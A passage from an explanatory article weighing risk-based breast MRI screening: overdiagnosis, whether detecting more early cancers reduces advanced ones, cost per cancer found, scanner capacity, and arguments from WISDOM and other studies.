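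Salim and colleagues argue that the cancers in their trial were worth finding, since most were invasive and several involved more than one tumour. These features make overdiagnosis less likely but don't rule it out, because some invasive cancers grow very slowly. A count of all cancers in both groups over many years would be better evidence. If the MRI group still had more after ten years, the extra ones would probably be overdiagnosed.

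Finding more cancers early may not lead to fewer advanced ones. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a study of high-risk women, published in November 2026, in which MRI detected more early cancers than mammography but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancer. The study still recommends that these women discuss MRI with a doctor. Advanced cancer is uncommon among women who have regular screening, so a study must be very large to detect a modest fall. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the number of cancers found as proof of benefit. ScreenTrustMRI also counted late cancers, but it too is far from showing fewer deaths.

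The cost of finding a cancer with MRI depends heavily on how well the score selects women. Salim and colleagues assumed that an MRI costs ten times as much as a mammogram. Swedish screening finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, or one per 200. At 64 cancers per 1,000 MRIs, finding one takes about 16 MRIs, which cost as much as 160 mammograms. At the DENSE rate, finding one costs as much as about 600 mammograms. For women above 3% in the Allix5 example who have an MRI every year, it would cost as much as at least 1,100. These sums leave out biopsies and treatment, and American prices differ, but they show why a good result in the top 7% of women can't justify scanning the top 60%.

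There may not be enough MRI scanners for every woman with a high score. Suppose a group of clinics screens 20,000 women a year. Offering an MRI to the 7.6% with the highest scores would send about 1,500 women for one. A risk threshold of 3% would send about 6,000, and a threshold of 1.7% about 12,000. DenseBreast-info warns that routine MRI for older women could make women with a much higher risk wait longer. Scanners are also scarcer in rural areas. If a high score leads to an MRI only for women who live near a large hospital and can pay for it, using the score could widen existing gaps in care.

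Supporters of risk-based screening reply that current screening already causes these harms, regardless of a woman's risk. Esserman and colleagues point out that three-quarters of the biopsies that follow screening in the United States find no cancer. If low-risk women had fewer mammograms, they would have fewer false alarms, and the money saved could pay for MRI scans for women more likely to benefit. Strand argues against using breast density alone to decide who gets extra scans, because health systems lack the capacity to offer them to every woman with dense breasts. He also suggests a cheaper response to a high score, having the radiologist look at the same mammogram again, though American companies can't market their risk tools for that purpose.

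The argument is sound if clinics do screen low-risk women less. In WISDOM, women and their doctors took up the extra scans more readily than they gave up mammograms, and MRI use rose even among women for whom the researchers had not recommended it. DeepHealth presents Mammo Risk as a way to watch high-risk women more closely and does not propose screening others less. If clinics use it that way, they will probably do more scans overall. Whether women benefit will depend on how many treatable cancers those scans find that the next mammogram would have found too late.
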